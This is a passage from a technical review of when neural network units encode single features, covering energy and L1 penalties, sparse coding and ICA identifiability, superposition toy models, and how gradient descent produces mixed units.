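Uniqueness does not imply alignment, because a unique set of optimal units can be mixed. The paired codes also show how much depends on the first assumption. For the data points (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation vectors have an inner product of 0 in the aligned paired code and 0.5 in the code rotated by 45 degrees, so the two codes have different similarity matrices. Each code is the only one with its similarity matrix, apart from the order of the units, but both codes are optimal, so minimizing the loss does not determine the similarity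 matrix.

### Deep networks with cubed inputs

An early layer of a deep network may be unable to represent the features linearly. This happened in an experiment by Whittington and colleagues, who applied an orthogonal mixture to six features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and used the cubes of the mixed variables as inputs. Every hidden layer had 180 to 188 units and its own energy penalties, but only the later layers became aligned.

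The mixing in the first layer was unavoidable. With two features and the 37-degree rotation, the inputs are

x₁ = (0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂)³
x₂ = (0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂)³

A first-layer unit receives a weighted sum c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ plus a bias. For the unit to depend on only one feature, the terms in e₁²e₂ and e₁e₂² must both cancel. The first requires c₂ = 1.33c₁ and the second c₂ = −0.75c₁, so both weights must be zero. Any unit in this layer that responds to the input is therefore mixed. Later layers do not have this restriction, because the layers before them can approximate a cube root with many short straight pieces.

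Whittington and colleagues conjecture that the penalties push every layer to be as linear in the features and as aligned as possible. On this view, alignment appears at the depth where the activity becomes linear in the features. The experiment fits the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

Even in the last hidden layer, the linear readout is not enough to explain the alignment. The corrected theorem also assumes that the code is linear in the features, and the paired code violates this assumption even though it is a ReLU layer with a linear readout. Zhou and Klindt's derivation of linearity does not apply here, because it requires equal numbers of units and features, and this layer had 180 units for six features. The corrigendum describes the evidence for nonlinear codes as empirical. The energy argument alone does not explain why the trained networks ended up with aligned units when they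 had enough units for mixed paired codes.

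## Do sparse inputs favour single units?

"Sparsity" can describe the data or the loss. An input is sparse if each feature is zero most of the time. A sparsity penalty is a term in the loss, usually the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute activity of all the units. A network can have either one without the other. Whether an L1 penalty aligns units depends on how the features are distributed, and it works well when the inputs are sparse. Under the squared energy penalty, sparse inputs can make mixing features incur a lower penalty.

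### An L1 penalty before and after a rotation

A linear code that has no bias and allows negative activity can represent two independent features with one unit each, e₁ and e₂. Rotating this aligned code by 45 degrees gives the units (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Both codes have the same squared energy, but their summed absolute activity differs.

If the features are uniform between −1 and 1, each has a mean absolute value of 1/2, so the aligned code has a total of 1. The sum and the difference of the features each have a mean absolute value of 2/3, so the rotated code, which mixes the features, has a lower total of 2 × (2/3)/√2 ≈ 0.94.

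Now let each feature be nonzero with probability p, taking the values −1 and +1 equally often. The aligned total is 2p. For the rotated code:

- Exactly one feature is active with probability 2p(1 − p). The sum then has an absolute value of 1.
- Both are active with probability p². The sum is then ±2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean absolute value is again 1.

The same holds for the difference, so the rotated total is √2 p(2 − p). The aligned total is smaller when p is below 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

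| Features | Aligned | Rotated 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1, never zero | 2 | 1.41 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Laplace (a sharp peak and heavy tails), scale 1 | 2 | 2.12 |
| −1 or +1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

This happens because the penalty favours rotations that put long activation vectors on the axes. The absolute values in a vector of length 1 add up to 1 on an axis and 1.41 on a diagonal. For uniform features, the longest vectors are the corners of a square, and a 45-degree rotation moves them onto the axes. For sparse features with p = 0.1, about 95% of the nonzero inputs have only one active feature, so the aligned code already has them on the axes.

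### Why the penalty failed on uniform features

Whittington and colleagues trained their shallow linear networks, with six uniform features, under L1 penalties of various strengths, and the units stayed mixed. They give the same geometric explanation for this result. Their features ran from 0 to 1 rather than from −1 to 1, but a 45-degree rotation still reduces the total from 1 to 0.94.

An L1 penalty on the weights did not align the units either. One likely reason is that the incoming weights connect units to the mixed inputs rather than to the features, so a unit with few nonzero weights can still depend on many features.

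They conclude that a ReLU aligns units because it makes activity nonnegative, not because it makes activity sparse. The experiment supports this for uniform features. It doesn't rule out that sparsity also contributes when the features themselves are sparse, and another of their experiments shows that it can. They trained autoencoders with a ten-unit code on six categories, only one of which was present at a time. Here an L1 penalty did align the units, as did their usual combination of nonnegativity and energy penalties. With one category present at a time, an aligned code puts every activation vector on an axis.

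### Independent component analysis can handle both cases

Independent component analysis recovers both sparse and uniform features because it doesn't have to minimise absolute activity. For uniform features, the aligned code has the largest summed absolute activity of all rotations, so an algorithm could find it by maximising this sum, whereas an L1 penalty minimises it.

An ICA algorithm therefore has to match its objective to the features. *Blind Source Separation* (2016) calls flat distributions such as the uniform "sub-Gaussian" and spiky, heavy-tailed ones such as the Laplace "super-Gaussian". Speech and images tend to be super-Gaussian. The Infomax algorithm with a logistic nonlinearity separated super-Gaussian features but failed on sub-Gaussian ones. A cubic nonlinearity is a simple alternative for sub-Gaussian features. *Learning Bijective Feature Maps for Linear ICA* (2020) describes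 the choice of nonlinearity as a claim about which kind of features the data contain. ICA can recover both kinds with a suitable nonlinearity. In *σ-PCA* (2023), FastICA and a nonlinear version of principal component analysis each recovered two uniform features from 1,000 points, and did the same for two Laplace features.

The usual test for the two kinds is kurtosis, the mean fourth power of a centred variable divided by its squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and 1/p for the three-valued features above, so those features are super-Gaussian only when p is below 1/3. The L1 penalty, however, is lower for the aligned code up to p = 0.59. At p = 1/3, a method based on kurtosis alone cannot distinguish the features from Gaussian ones, but the L1 totals still differ, at 0.67 for the aligned code and 0.79 for the rotated one. As Forré notes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*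 (2026), identifiability requires only that the features are not Gaussian, even if their kurtosis is 3.

### Local and global minima

For the three-valued features, a code rotated by an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees has a total of

2p[cos θ + (1 − p) sin θ]

If p is below 1, this rises as soon as θ moves away from zero, so the aligned code is always a local minimum among rotations, even when it isn't the best one. With p = 0.8, the total is 1.60 for the aligned code, rises to 1.63 at 11 degrees, and falls to 1.36 at 45 degrees. The optimal code here is mixed, so neither of the first two claims holds, but gradient descent that starts close enough to the aligned code would converge to it.

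The problem is exact cancellation, since e₁ − e₂ is zero whenever both features are active with the same sign. If active features have Gaussian sizes instead, they almost never cancel exactly. At p = 0.8, the code rotated by 45 degrees then has a total about 8% higher than the aligned one, and the aligned code has the lowest total of any rotation at every p below 1.

Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, studied features of this kind when the network receives a mixture x = De. In dictionary learning, the algorithm must find both the code and the matrix D, called the dictionary. They required the dictionary's columns to have length 1, so that the code could not shrink at the expense of the readout. Their condition for two features has a short derivation. Let the true columns d₁ and d₂ have cosine μ, and replace d₁ with d₁ − qd₂, rescaled to length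 1, where q is small and positive. To reconstruct the same data, the units must change as follows:

- The first unit becomes (1 − qμ)e₁, which lowers the total in proportion to μ.
- The second becomes e₂ + qe₁. When e₂ is zero, which has probability 1 − p, this adds q|e₁|. When e₂ is active, positive and negative changes cancel on average.

The net change is proportional to 1 − p − μ. A negative q gives 1 − p + μ, and changes to the other column give the same two expressions. The aligned code is therefore a local minimum if |μ| < 1 − p, but not if |μ| > 1 − p. The columns can have a cosine of up to 0.9 when p = 0.1, but only up to 0.2 when p = 0.8.

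*Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) extended the analysis to other distributions, including nonnegative features. Suppose there are 100 features, exactly ten are active at a time, and every pair of columns has the same positive cosine. If the active features take Gaussian values of either sign, the aligned code is a local minimum up to a cosine of 0.29. If they take the absolute values of those Gaussians instead, it is a local minimum for every positive cosine below 1.

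They also give an example in which the true dictionary is a local minimum but not the global one. Two features are each active with probability 0.67 and are nearly equal in size when both are active. The three-valued features behave similarly at the same probability, with totals of 1.34 for the aligned code and 1.26 for the rotated one.

Even when the true dictionary isn't the global minimum, its sharpness can distinguish it from the others. At a sharp minimum, the loss rises in proportion to the distance moved, like |t| near zero rather than t². Wang and colleagues prove that if the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum, it is the only sharp one, up to order and sign. Their proof also assumes that active features almost never cancel exactly. The three-valued features violate this assumption, and the code rotated by 45 degrees is then a second sharp minimum. The theorem suggests testing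 whether a learned dictionary is sharp, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the sharp minimum.

### When exact sparsity identifies the features

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, replace the L1 penalty with a hard limit of at most k active features, out of m, in any input. They ask when every code that meets this limit and reconstructs the data exactly must contain the true features. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) lists their work as one of only three studies that assume nothing about the features beyond sparsity.

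Their main requirement, the spark condition, is that the mixing matrix D maps different k-sparse feature vectors to different data. Equivalently, if m is at least 2k, every 2k columns of D must be linearly independent. D can have fewer rows than columns, so the data can have fewer dimensions than there are features.

The proof is simple for k = 1, where each input is a multiple of one column of D. Any other code with one active unit per input must have a readout column in the same direction. Two features can't share a readout column, because their columns in D would then be parallel, which the spark condition forbids. With m units and m features, each unit must therefore encode exactly one feature.

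For larger k, inputs with the same active features lie in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by those features' columns. Given enough inputs for each set of active features, any other k-sparse code must have the same subspaces. The intersections of these subspaces identify the individual columns. With k = 2, for example, the plane spanned by columns 1 and 2 meets the plane spanned by columns 1 and 3 only along column 1.

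The theorem needs examples of every possible set of active features. If the sizes of the active features are random, k + 1 examples of each set of k features are enough. That means 135 examples for ten features with two active, but about 450 million for a hundred features with five active. Hillar and Sommer expect that fewer examples would also be enough.

An experiment with natural images illustrates the result. A random matrix compressed small image patches to half their dimension, and sparse coding on the compressed patches learned a dictionary that looked like noise. But correlating each unit's activity with the original patches revealed the oriented edge patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. Units can therefore encode single features even when their readout weights look random.

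Hillar and Sommer prove that every admissible code is aligned. They don't show that a particular training method finds such a code, and their theorem doesn't cover codes with more units than features.

### Sharing a unit costs less when features are rare

Squared energy treats sparse features differently. Let two independent features be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, with p at most 1/2. A unit that adds them, w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ with positive weights, needs no bias. Its energy is

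p(w₁² + w₂²) + 2p²w₁w₂

The activity energy of two separate units with the same weights would contain only the first term. The extra energy from sharing a unit comes only from inputs in which both features are active, which occur with probability p². If the features were never active together, sharing would require no extra activity energy.

A unit that subtracts one feature from the other, w₁e₁ − w₂e₂, needs a bias of w₂ to keep its activity nonnegative. The bias is present on every input, including the many inputs on which neither feature is active. The cost formula of Dorrell and colleagues puts the extra energy at

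(1 − 2p)w₂² + 2p(1 − p)w₁w₂

which approaches w₂² as the features become rarer. With both weights equal to 1, the energies are:

| p | Separate units | e₁ + e₂ | e₁ − e₂ + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.0202 | 1.02 |

Adding two features in one unit raises the energy by a fraction p, which is close to zero for rare features. Subtracting one feature from another still carries an energy penalty, however rare the features are. Every rotation other than a reordering of the units has some negative weights, so rotated codes still carry this penalty when inputs are sparse.

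ReLU units can avoid the bias by splitting a variable between an ON unit and an OFF unit, but in the earlier example with p = 0.1, the rotated code still had a higher loss than the aligned one. A sparse on-off feature does not need such a pair, because by the threshold in *Convex Efficient Coding*, a single unit encodes it best when p is below 1/2.

The L1 penalty is no higher when one unit adds two nonnegative features than when each feature has its own unit, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. But the penalty does rise when one feature is spread over several units. If a column of M has length 1, its absolute values add up to 1 when the feature is on one unit and to 1.41 when it is split equally between two, while the squared energy is the same in both cases.

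With squared energy and rare features, most of the remaining pressure against same-sign mixing comes from the readout. Suppose two units encode two features with p = 0.01, and each unit has weight 1 on its own feature and 0.1 on the other. The product of energy and squared readout norm is then 4.3% higher than for the aligned code. Joint activity of the two features accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points of that increase. If there are fewer units than features, the readout can't separate them all, and the low penalty for sharing units becomes much more important.

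Overlap between the columns of D can also remove the readout's pressure. Applied to these features with a very small weight penalty, the condition in *Convex Efficient Coding* says that the optimal linear code is aligned only if the cosine c between the columns satisfies

−(1 − p) < c < p

For p = 0.1, a positive cosine of 0.14 is already too large, and cosines of this magnitude are typical for random columns with 50 rows. Under the L1 penalty, the aligned code withstands more overlap of either sign when features are rarer, but here it withstands less positive overlap. The departure from alignment can still be very small. In a symmetric two-unit code with c = 0.14, the best weight on the other feature is only about 0.01.

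## What happens when there are more features than units?

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that superposition always produces mixed units. A layer with fewer units than features can therefore drop the surplus features and stay aligned, or keep some of them and have mixed units. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that some units may still respond to a single feature in the second case.

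How often the features are active largely determines which option gives the lower loss. Elhage and colleagues showed this with two small networks that became the starting point for most later work on superposition.

### Storing features in a linear hidden layer

The first network compresses n features into m hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx
y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, and column Wᵢ of W is the direction that encodes feature i. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by its feature's importance Iᵢ.

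The hidden layer has no nonlinearity, and the output depends on W only through WᵀW. Rotating the hidden space therefore leaves the output unchanged, so features can point in any direction even when there are enough dimensions for all of them. In this model, a feature with a "dedicated dimension" has a direction orthogonal to all the others, but that direction need not be a unit's axis.

Without the output ReLU, the loss has the form

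Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum measures the benefit of representing features, and each of its terms falls to zero as the length of Wᵢ approaches 1. The second measures interference, the false signal at output j when feature i is active. In this linear network, encoding more than m features never lowers the loss. For two equally important features and one dimension, W = (1, 0) gives a loss of 1. Storing both features as (1, −1) raises the loss to 2, and shrinking the weights to (0.71, −0.71) only brings it back to 1.

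The output ReLU changes this result because it removes negative interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives an example with three colours in two dimensions: red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). If only red is active, with value 1, the three outputs before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input exactly. If red and green are both active, each with value 1, the final outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the red and green values are too small. In this example, sharing dimensions causes errors only when features are active together.

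### The phase change

Elhage and colleagues studied two features, with importances 1 and I, in one dimension. They compared dropping the first feature, dropping the second, and storing both in opposite directions. A code that drops a feature can still use the bias to output that feature's average, which leaves a mean squared error of p/3 − p²/4. A code that stores the features in opposite directions outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These outputs are exact unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6.

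| Code | Loss |
|---|---|
| W = (1, 0), drops the second feature | I × (p/3 − p²/4) |
| W = (0, 1), drops the first feature | p/3 − p²/4 |
| W = (1, −1), keeps both | (1 + I) × p²/6 |

As features become rarer, the loss from dropping one shrinks in proportion to p, but the loss from sharing shrinks in proportion to p². Sharing is therefore better when p is below a threshold. If I is at most 1, this threshold is 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 57% for equally important features and 16% for I = 0.1.

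The best code changes abruptly where two of these loss curves cross, which is why Elhage and colleagues call the switch a phase change. They trained networks with I from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01, and found regions similar to the calculated ones. With three features in two dimensions, the third feature can share a dimension with one of the others, or the other two can share one and leave the third a dimension of its own.

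In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without biases. He found another solution, close to W = (0.71, 0.71), when the features are dense and both important. In this solution the hidden unit adds the two features, so dense inputs do not guarantee a dedicated unit. If the network has biases and the features are equally important, this solution has the same loss as dropping one feature.

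Larger networks followed the same trend. With five features of varying importance in two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs represented the two most important features in orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks also tended to use orthogonal directions for features that were active together, and opposite directions along a shared dimension for features that were never active together.

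### When the hidden units have their own ReLU

The second network applies a ReLU to the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx)
y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

This gives the hidden layer a privileged basis, so W shows directly which features each unit encodes. Elhage and colleagues gave the network ten features and five units, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss, so the results describe the best codes they found rather than what a single training run usually produces.

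| Probability p that a feature is active | Best code found |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | All five units dedicated to one feature each |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Three dedicated units; two units share three features |
| 0.15 | Two dedicated units; three units share five features |
| 0.12 | One dedicated unit; four units share six features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | All units mixed; eight features encoded |
| 0.04 or less | All units mixed; each feature uses its own pair of units |

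In the last row, all ten features fit because five units form exactly ten different pairs.

One weakness of this model, which Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, is that its task doesn't require the hidden ReLU. If the hidden units have biases, training makes the biases positive, so the units stay above zero and behave linearly. Without biases, a network with enough features can simulate a bias by averaging over those features. This model lacks the energy penalty that discourages large biases in the theorems of Whittington and colleagues.

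### The absolute-value task

Elhage and colleagues then chose a task that does need the hidden ReLU. They now drew active features uniformly between −1 and 1, and trained the network to output each feature's absolute value. They also let the incoming and outgoing weights differ. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution needs two units per feature if features don't share units. A network with three features and six units learned this solution.

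These are ON–OFF pairs, like those in the mixed code that could rotate freely. They cannot rotate freely here because the readout adds the two units of a pair instead of subtracting one from the other, so their bends no longer cancel. After a 45-degree rotation, for instance, the units bend only where x₁ + x₂ = 0 or x₁ − x₂ = 0, so no weighted sum of them can reproduce the bend of |x₁| at x₁ = 0.

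The main experiment had 100 features but only 40 units, which could represent only 20 features without sharing. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before. When features were active at least 30% of the time, every unit was dedicated to one feature. A few units were slightly mixed at 10%, and at 3% a small number were highly mixed and encoded the less important features. By 0.1%, all the units were highly mixed. At intermediate levels, some units were dedicated to important features while others were mixed. Many units also had one large weight and several small ones, so they would look dedicated to anyone who checked only their strongest responses.

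In one of these networks, some features shared a unit unequally. Suppose a unit receives 2x₁ − ½x₂ and contributes to the first output with weight ½ and to the second with weight 2:

- If only x₂ is active, at −1, the unit's activity is 0.5. The second output correctly gets 1, and the first gets an error of only 0.25.
- If only x₁ is active, at 1, the unit's activity is 2. The first output correctly gets 1, but the second gets an error of 4.

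A second unit corrects the large error by responding to x₁ and pushing the second output below zero, where the output ReLU removes it.

Elhage and colleagues report that an L1 penalty on hidden activity easily eliminates superposition in these small networks. The loss then rises because the network stops representing some of the less important features.

### How much of a dimension does a feature get?

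Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure sharing by a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension that it uses:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i. A feature has capacity 1 if its direction is orthogonal to all the others, and 0 if the network does not represent it. Two equally strong features in opposite directions each have a capacity of 1/2, and the three colours above each have a capacity of 2/3.

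The capacities can't add up to more than m. Let G = WᵀW. Its rank is at most m, so its columns span a subspace of at most m dimensions. Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between column i of G and the i-th coordinate unit vector, so it can't exceed the squared length of that unit vector's projection onto the subspace. Over all the coordinate unit vectors, these squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

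Training therefore divides a fixed amount of capacity among the features. In the best allocation, extra capacity lowers the loss at the same rate for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. Otherwise, moving some capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still lower the loss faster than this rate when the feature already has nearly all of one, and it gets nothing if even the first small amount would lower the loss more slowly. Fractions appear only when returns diminish. If returns increase, concentrating capacity lowers the loss more, and every feature gets a full dimension or none.

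Scherlis and colleagues solved this problem for a network that has to compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network squares the activity of each hidden unit and adds the squares, plus a bias. For independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis k, the loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

As before, the first sum rewards representing features and the second penalizes interference. Sparse features have high kurtosis k, which gives the first sum more weight. If k is below 3, the m most important features get a full dimension each and the others get nothing. If k is above 3, some features may get a fraction of a dimension. For features that are active with probability p and uniform around zero when active, k = 1.8/p, so sharing begins when p falls below 0.6. This is close to the 57% threshold in the first toy model, though the tasks differ.

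Suppose there are six features and three dimensions, and five of the features have importance 1. Their formulas give these limits for the sixth:

| p | Kurtosis | Gets nothing if its importance is below | Gets a full dimension if its importance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

A feature can have a full dimension without having its own unit, because rotating W leaves every capacity unchanged. Rotation doesn't change this network's output either, even though each unit has its own nonlinearity, because the sum of the squared activities is the squared length of Wx. Capacity therefore describes which features can share dimensions, but not whether those features align with units.

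### Partial and full representation

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied the first toy model at a much larger scale. In the main experiment, 10,000 features were equally important and equally frequent, with an average of 50 active at a time. Even so, narrow networks represented some features well and almost entirely dropped the rest. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width every feature had a direction of similar length.

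They found that, for sparse inputs, the critical width grows roughly in proportion to a × log(n/a), where a is the average number of active features. For their main experiment this expression, which leaves out a constant factor, is about 265. The transition occurs because the error from dropping a feature is the same at any width, while interference decreases as the network gets wider. Their derivation treats interference as Gaussian noise, but its predictions agreed well with the trained networks.

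Neither phase is aligned, and even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions. Guo and colleagues also prove that a code without superposition is not optimal when features are independent and rarely active. A network that represents m features in orthogonal directions and drops the rest can add one more in the direction opposite to an existing feature. This removes an error proportional to p and adds one proportional to p². No aligned code is therefore optimal here, so the first of the three claims fails.

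When some features were more frequent than others, the networks dropped the rarest ones first. The critical width also increased, and frequent features took up more of the hidden space.

### Computing with shared units

In the first toy model, the hidden layer only stores features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how many units a network needs to compute new features from old ones. The basic task is to compute the AND of every pair in a list of on/off features, only a few of which are on at once.

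The direct solution uses one unit for each pair of inputs x₁ and x₂, with activity ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Each unit mixes two inputs but is aligned with one output feature. For 1,000 inputs, this solution needs 499,500 units.

Their alternative connects each unit to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that the unit is active when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To find the AND of two inputs, the readout averages all the units connected to both. Suppose there are 5,000 units, each connected to any given input with probability 0.1. About 50 units are then connected to any given pair:

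- If only those two inputs are on, all 50 units have activity 1, so the average is 1.
- If one of them is on together with some third input, only the units that are also connected to the third input are active. That is about a tenth of them, so the average is about 0.1 instead of 0.

This network approximates all 499,500 ANDs using about one unit for every 100 ANDs. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error and a fixed limit on how many inputs are on, the required number of units grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. Random Gaussian weights also work with a suitable readout. For deep networks, they add error-correcting layers between steps, which lets a network imitate a circuit with M gates per layer using roughly M^(2/3) units per layer.

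An aligned code needs at least one unit per output, so its disadvantage relative to mixed codes grows with the number of features. But the results on mixed codes are existence proofs for sparse, on/off features in very large networks. They don't show that these codes are optimal or that training finds them.

An earlier experiment seemed to show a trained network computing the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs with 50 units. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced its success to the training targets, which unintentionally contained a mixture of the other inputs. When they removed the mixture, networks trained on sparse inputs did no better than one that computes 50 of the ReLUs and ignores the rest.

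Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks on the corrected task, with each input active 2% of the time (*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, 2026). Networks trained on squared error learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest, while those trained on the fourth power of the error learned all 100 about equally well. In the latter networks, each feature strongly activated five to seven units and each unit served ten to twelve features, much as in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. Every other exponent tested above 2 produced the same kind of solution.

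A small example shows why 2 is the dividing line. Suppose one unit serves two features, and only one feature is active at a time, with value 1. If the unit is dedicated to the first feature, the only error is 1, which occurs when the second is active. If the features share the unit equally, both outputs are always ½, which makes four errors of ½ across the two cases. The total squared error is 1 either way, but the total fourth-power error is 1 for the dedicated unit and ¼ for the shared one.

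The same limit holds for the full network. When one positive input is active at a time, the network's responses to the 100 inputs form a matrix of rank at most 50. No such matrix has a lower total squared error than one that gets 50 features right and drops the other 50.

The networks of Elhage and colleagues are not subject to this limit because their output ReLU can remove interference. The output here is linear, so with squared error a network can end up with dedicated units and no representation of half its features, even when the features are very sparse.

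## Does gradient descent reach the aligned solution?

Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks to find the best codes for ten features and five units, and kept the one with the lowest loss. Ordinarily, a network is trained once from random weights, and training stops where the gradient vanishes, which may be a poor local minimum or one of many equally good solutions. Training can also stall for a long time near a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. All of this can happen even though the loss is convex over similarity matrices.

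### A minimum that training rarely reaches

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, study a case where they can follow the whole path of training. A network with one hidden ReLU layer learns to output a target number for each of n mutually orthogonal training inputs. The initial weights are close to zero, and the loss contains no penalty. Among the networks that fit the data exactly, those with the lowest weight energy have, ignoring duplicate units, one unit that responds to every input with a positive target and another that responds to every input with a negative target.

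Training can produce such a unit only if its random initial weights already make it active on every example with a positive target. When a unit's input is negative on a training example, the ReLU blocks the gradient from that example. Because the examples are orthogonal, updates from other examples can't change that input either, so the unit stays inactive on it. With 32 positive targets, a random unit has a 1 in 2³² chance, or about one in four billion, of starting out active on all of them.

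In the limit of very small initial weights, the network instead adds units one at a time. The loss stays flat while the network is near a saddle point, then drops abruptly when one unit grows and fits all the remaining targets of its sign on which it is active. If there are 32 positive targets of equal size and successive units fit 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 of them, the weight energy of those units is 2.2 times the minimum. Town and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total weight energy stays within a constant factor of the minimum.

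Training therefore ends near the lowest-energy solution but not at it, and a constant-factor difference in energy can matter a lot for alignment. In the earlier example with two uniform features, the fully mixed linear code had only 1.75 times the activity energy of the aligned one.

### Two features on one unit

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show that training can produce mixed units even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own, which they call incidental polysemanticity. A preliminary account, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a small autoencoder with n features and m units, where m is at least n. The network is like the first toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but it has no biases, and its loss includes an L1 penalty on hidden activity. Each training input contains exactly one active feature, with value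 1.

Let Wᵢ be the list of feature i's weights on all the units. The loss is

Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ max{0, Wᵢ·Wⱼ}² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

The first term pushes each Wᵢ towards length 1, the second penalizes interference, and the third is the L1 penalty. Only the L1 term gives the hidden layer a privileged basis.

Interference is weak early in training, so each feature develops almost independently. Apart from a constant factor, each positive weight w in Wᵢ then changes at the rate

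(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − λ

The growth term is proportional to the weight, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same rate. Weights above the threshold λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and those below it shrink. Suppose a feature has weights 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on three units, and λ = 0.1. The threshold is 0.43, so the first two weights grow and the third shrinks. The gap between the first two widens because the larger one grows faster. Eventually the second weight also falls below the threshold, leaving the feature on the first unit alone, with a weight of about 0.95. Negative weights behave the same way, with the sign reversed.

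The unit with the largest initial weight usually wins, and two features can have the same winner. If the initial weights are independent, this happens to any given pair with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1)/(2m)

With 100 features and 1,000 units, that is 4,950/1,000, or about five pairs.

Whether a collision lasts depends on the signs of the weights. If both features have positive weights on the shared unit, each produces a false signal at the other's output. The interference term then shrinks both weights until at least one reaches zero, and the unit stops representing that feature. If the weights have opposite signs, the false signals are negative and the output ReLU removes them, so both features can stay on the unit. About half of all collisions are harmless in this way, which leaves roughly n²/(4m) mixed units at the end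 of training.

| Features | Units | Expected colliding pairs | Expected mixed units after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 256 | 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 256 | 16,384 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units, and the number of mixed units roughly followed this formula. One unit per feature makes superposition unnecessary, but a network with n features needs about n²/4 units before the expected number of mixed units falls below one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), which proves that sparse autoencoders can recover features under certain assumptions, has a similar requirement. Its proof assumes at least n² units in order to find a separate starting unit for each of n features.

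In this model, a network with harmless collisions has the same loss as one with a separate unit for each feature, and both are optimal. Some optima are therefore aligned and others are not, and the random initialization determines which one training reaches. The L1 penalty moves each feature onto a single unit but doesn't ensure that different features get different units. Lecomte and colleagues find that noise in the units' activity can also lead to incidental mixing.

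One commenter on the preliminary account objected that the result depends on features never occurring together, and predicted far fewer mixed units if features did occur together. When two features with weights 1 and −1 on the same unit are both active, the unit has zero activation and both outputs are wrong. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect was worth measuring.

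Joint inputs would probably have to separate the features early in training. Once two features share a unit, moving a small weight ε to a spare unit raises the L1 penalty in proportion to ε, but reduces the error on joint inputs by at most an amount proportional to ε². Sharing a unit can therefore remain a local minimum even when it is no longer optimal.

*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests separating two features that share a unit by copying the unit, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights, and training for a few more steps. If the features compete for units as they do in this model, each will end up on the copy that gives it the larger weight. This would separate the two features about half the time, and repeating the procedure would separate most of the rest.

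In a trained network, this kind of mixing is hard to tell apart from superposition. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a researcher would have to recover more than m features from a layer with m dimensions to show that it holds more features than dimensions.

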